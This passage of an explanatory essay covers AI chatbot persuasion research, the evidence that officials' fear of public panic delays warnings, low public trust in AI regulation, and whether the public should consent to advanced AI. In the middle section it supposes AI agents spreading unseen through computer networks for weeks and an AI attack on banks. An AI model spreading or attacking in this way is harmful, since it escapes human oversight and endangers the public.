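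People are harder to persuade outside a study. These participants were paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that much attention. Opposing campaigns could also both use AI, which might cancel out much of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to promote.

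Tailoring messages to each person's psychology might make them more persuasive, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results, with a clear increase in one study and a small one in another. Teaching people to recognise personalised advertising would therefore be a poor defence on its own. Labelling messages as AI-generated is not a reliable defence either, since research so far has not found that it makes them less persuasive. Checking the accuracy of the models themselves would be more useful.

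### Panic and delay

Officials sometimes hold back bad news because they expect people to panic. Sociologists have studied fires, earthquakes and bombings since the 1950s and have rarely found crowds fleeing selfishly and without thought. After the 2005 bombings on London's transport system, the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues collected accounts from survivors and witnesses. They found many more reports of people helping strangers than of people pushing past them, even though nobody knew whether there would be another explosion.

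Leaders' fear of public panic can do more harm than panic itself. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) uses the phrase "elite panic" partly for leaders who overreact because they expect the public to overreact. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government had computer forecasts of where the radiation would drift but did not publish them promptly, and some residents of Namie fled into its path. A senior official later said the government had been afraid of causing panic. In March 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked "playing it down" when he talked about COVID-19 because he did not want to cause panic.

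This research supports giving people frank warnings, but only part of it applies to AI. People in a burning building can see the smoke and one another, and they know where the exit is, whereas AI agents might spread through computer networks for weeks without any visible sign. The greater danger would then be delay. Even on 11 September 2001, many people in the World Trade Center made telephone calls or collected their belongings before they left, and people who could not see the threat would probably wait longer.

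People may also rush to protect themselves in ways that are sensible for each person but harmful to everyone. In May 2021 a cyberattack led the Colonial Pipeline company to stop delivering fuel to the eastern United States, and drivers emptied thousands of petrol stations. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, rightly expecting others to do the same. A warning about an AI attack on banks should therefore include something that removes the reason to rush, such as a guarantee that deposits are safe.

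A warning about AI is effective only if people believe whoever gives it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Confidence also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government rose 20 points to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Changing the party in the White House would probably not resolve the lack of confidence, since The Pulse of NH reports that 49 percent of respondents trust neither party to handle AI.

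These questions are about regulation, and someone who distrusts federal AI policy may still follow instructions from a local fire chief or their own bank. Governments could find out whom people would believe by sending test warnings from different messengers and recording how many people respond to each. They could then have the most trusted messengers pass on a real warning, as long as they had been told enough to answer questions.

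### Whether to ask the public first

People may be ready to follow instructions in a crisis without having agreed to run the risk. One argument for asking them comes from medicine, where a surgeon needs the patient's consent to a dangerous operation even if the operation would help. AI companies are taking risks on behalf of everyone, and some of their leaders say those risks include human extinction. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" one of its conditions for lifting the ban. Voters can normally correct a decision by removing the government that made it, so the case for asking them beforehand is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse.

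The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient consents only for themselves, but if 60 percent of voters approved of superintelligence, the other 40 percent would face the same risk. People in other countries and future generations would have no vote. Refusing could also harm people, such as patients who might have lived if AI had found a cure sooner. A country that voted no would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere, unless it could persuade the builders to stop too.

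It is also unclear what a referendum on advanced AI would ask. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the transition will consist of many decisions by companies, schools and hospitals, with no single moment of entry. Votes on nuclear power show why having a single decision to vote on matters. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 against starting up a finished power station at Zwentendorf. The government could carry out that decision by leaving one building switched off, and the station never operated. In 1980 Swedes chose between three plans that all promised to phase out nuclear power eventually. Later governments could abandon those promises, and Sweden still runs six reactors.

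CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies. Such answers can guide a legislature, but they are not consent, because respondents have not had to weigh the drawbacks or hear the other side.

A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group of people time, evidence and expert witnesses to help them consider an issue. Ireland used one before its vote on abortion. Its 99 members began discussing the subject in November 2016, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Those 18 months allowed careful debate, but AI could change a great deal in that time. An assembly on AI would do better to discuss questions that will still matter at the end, such as who may halt a dangerous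 project and what evidence should allow it to resume.
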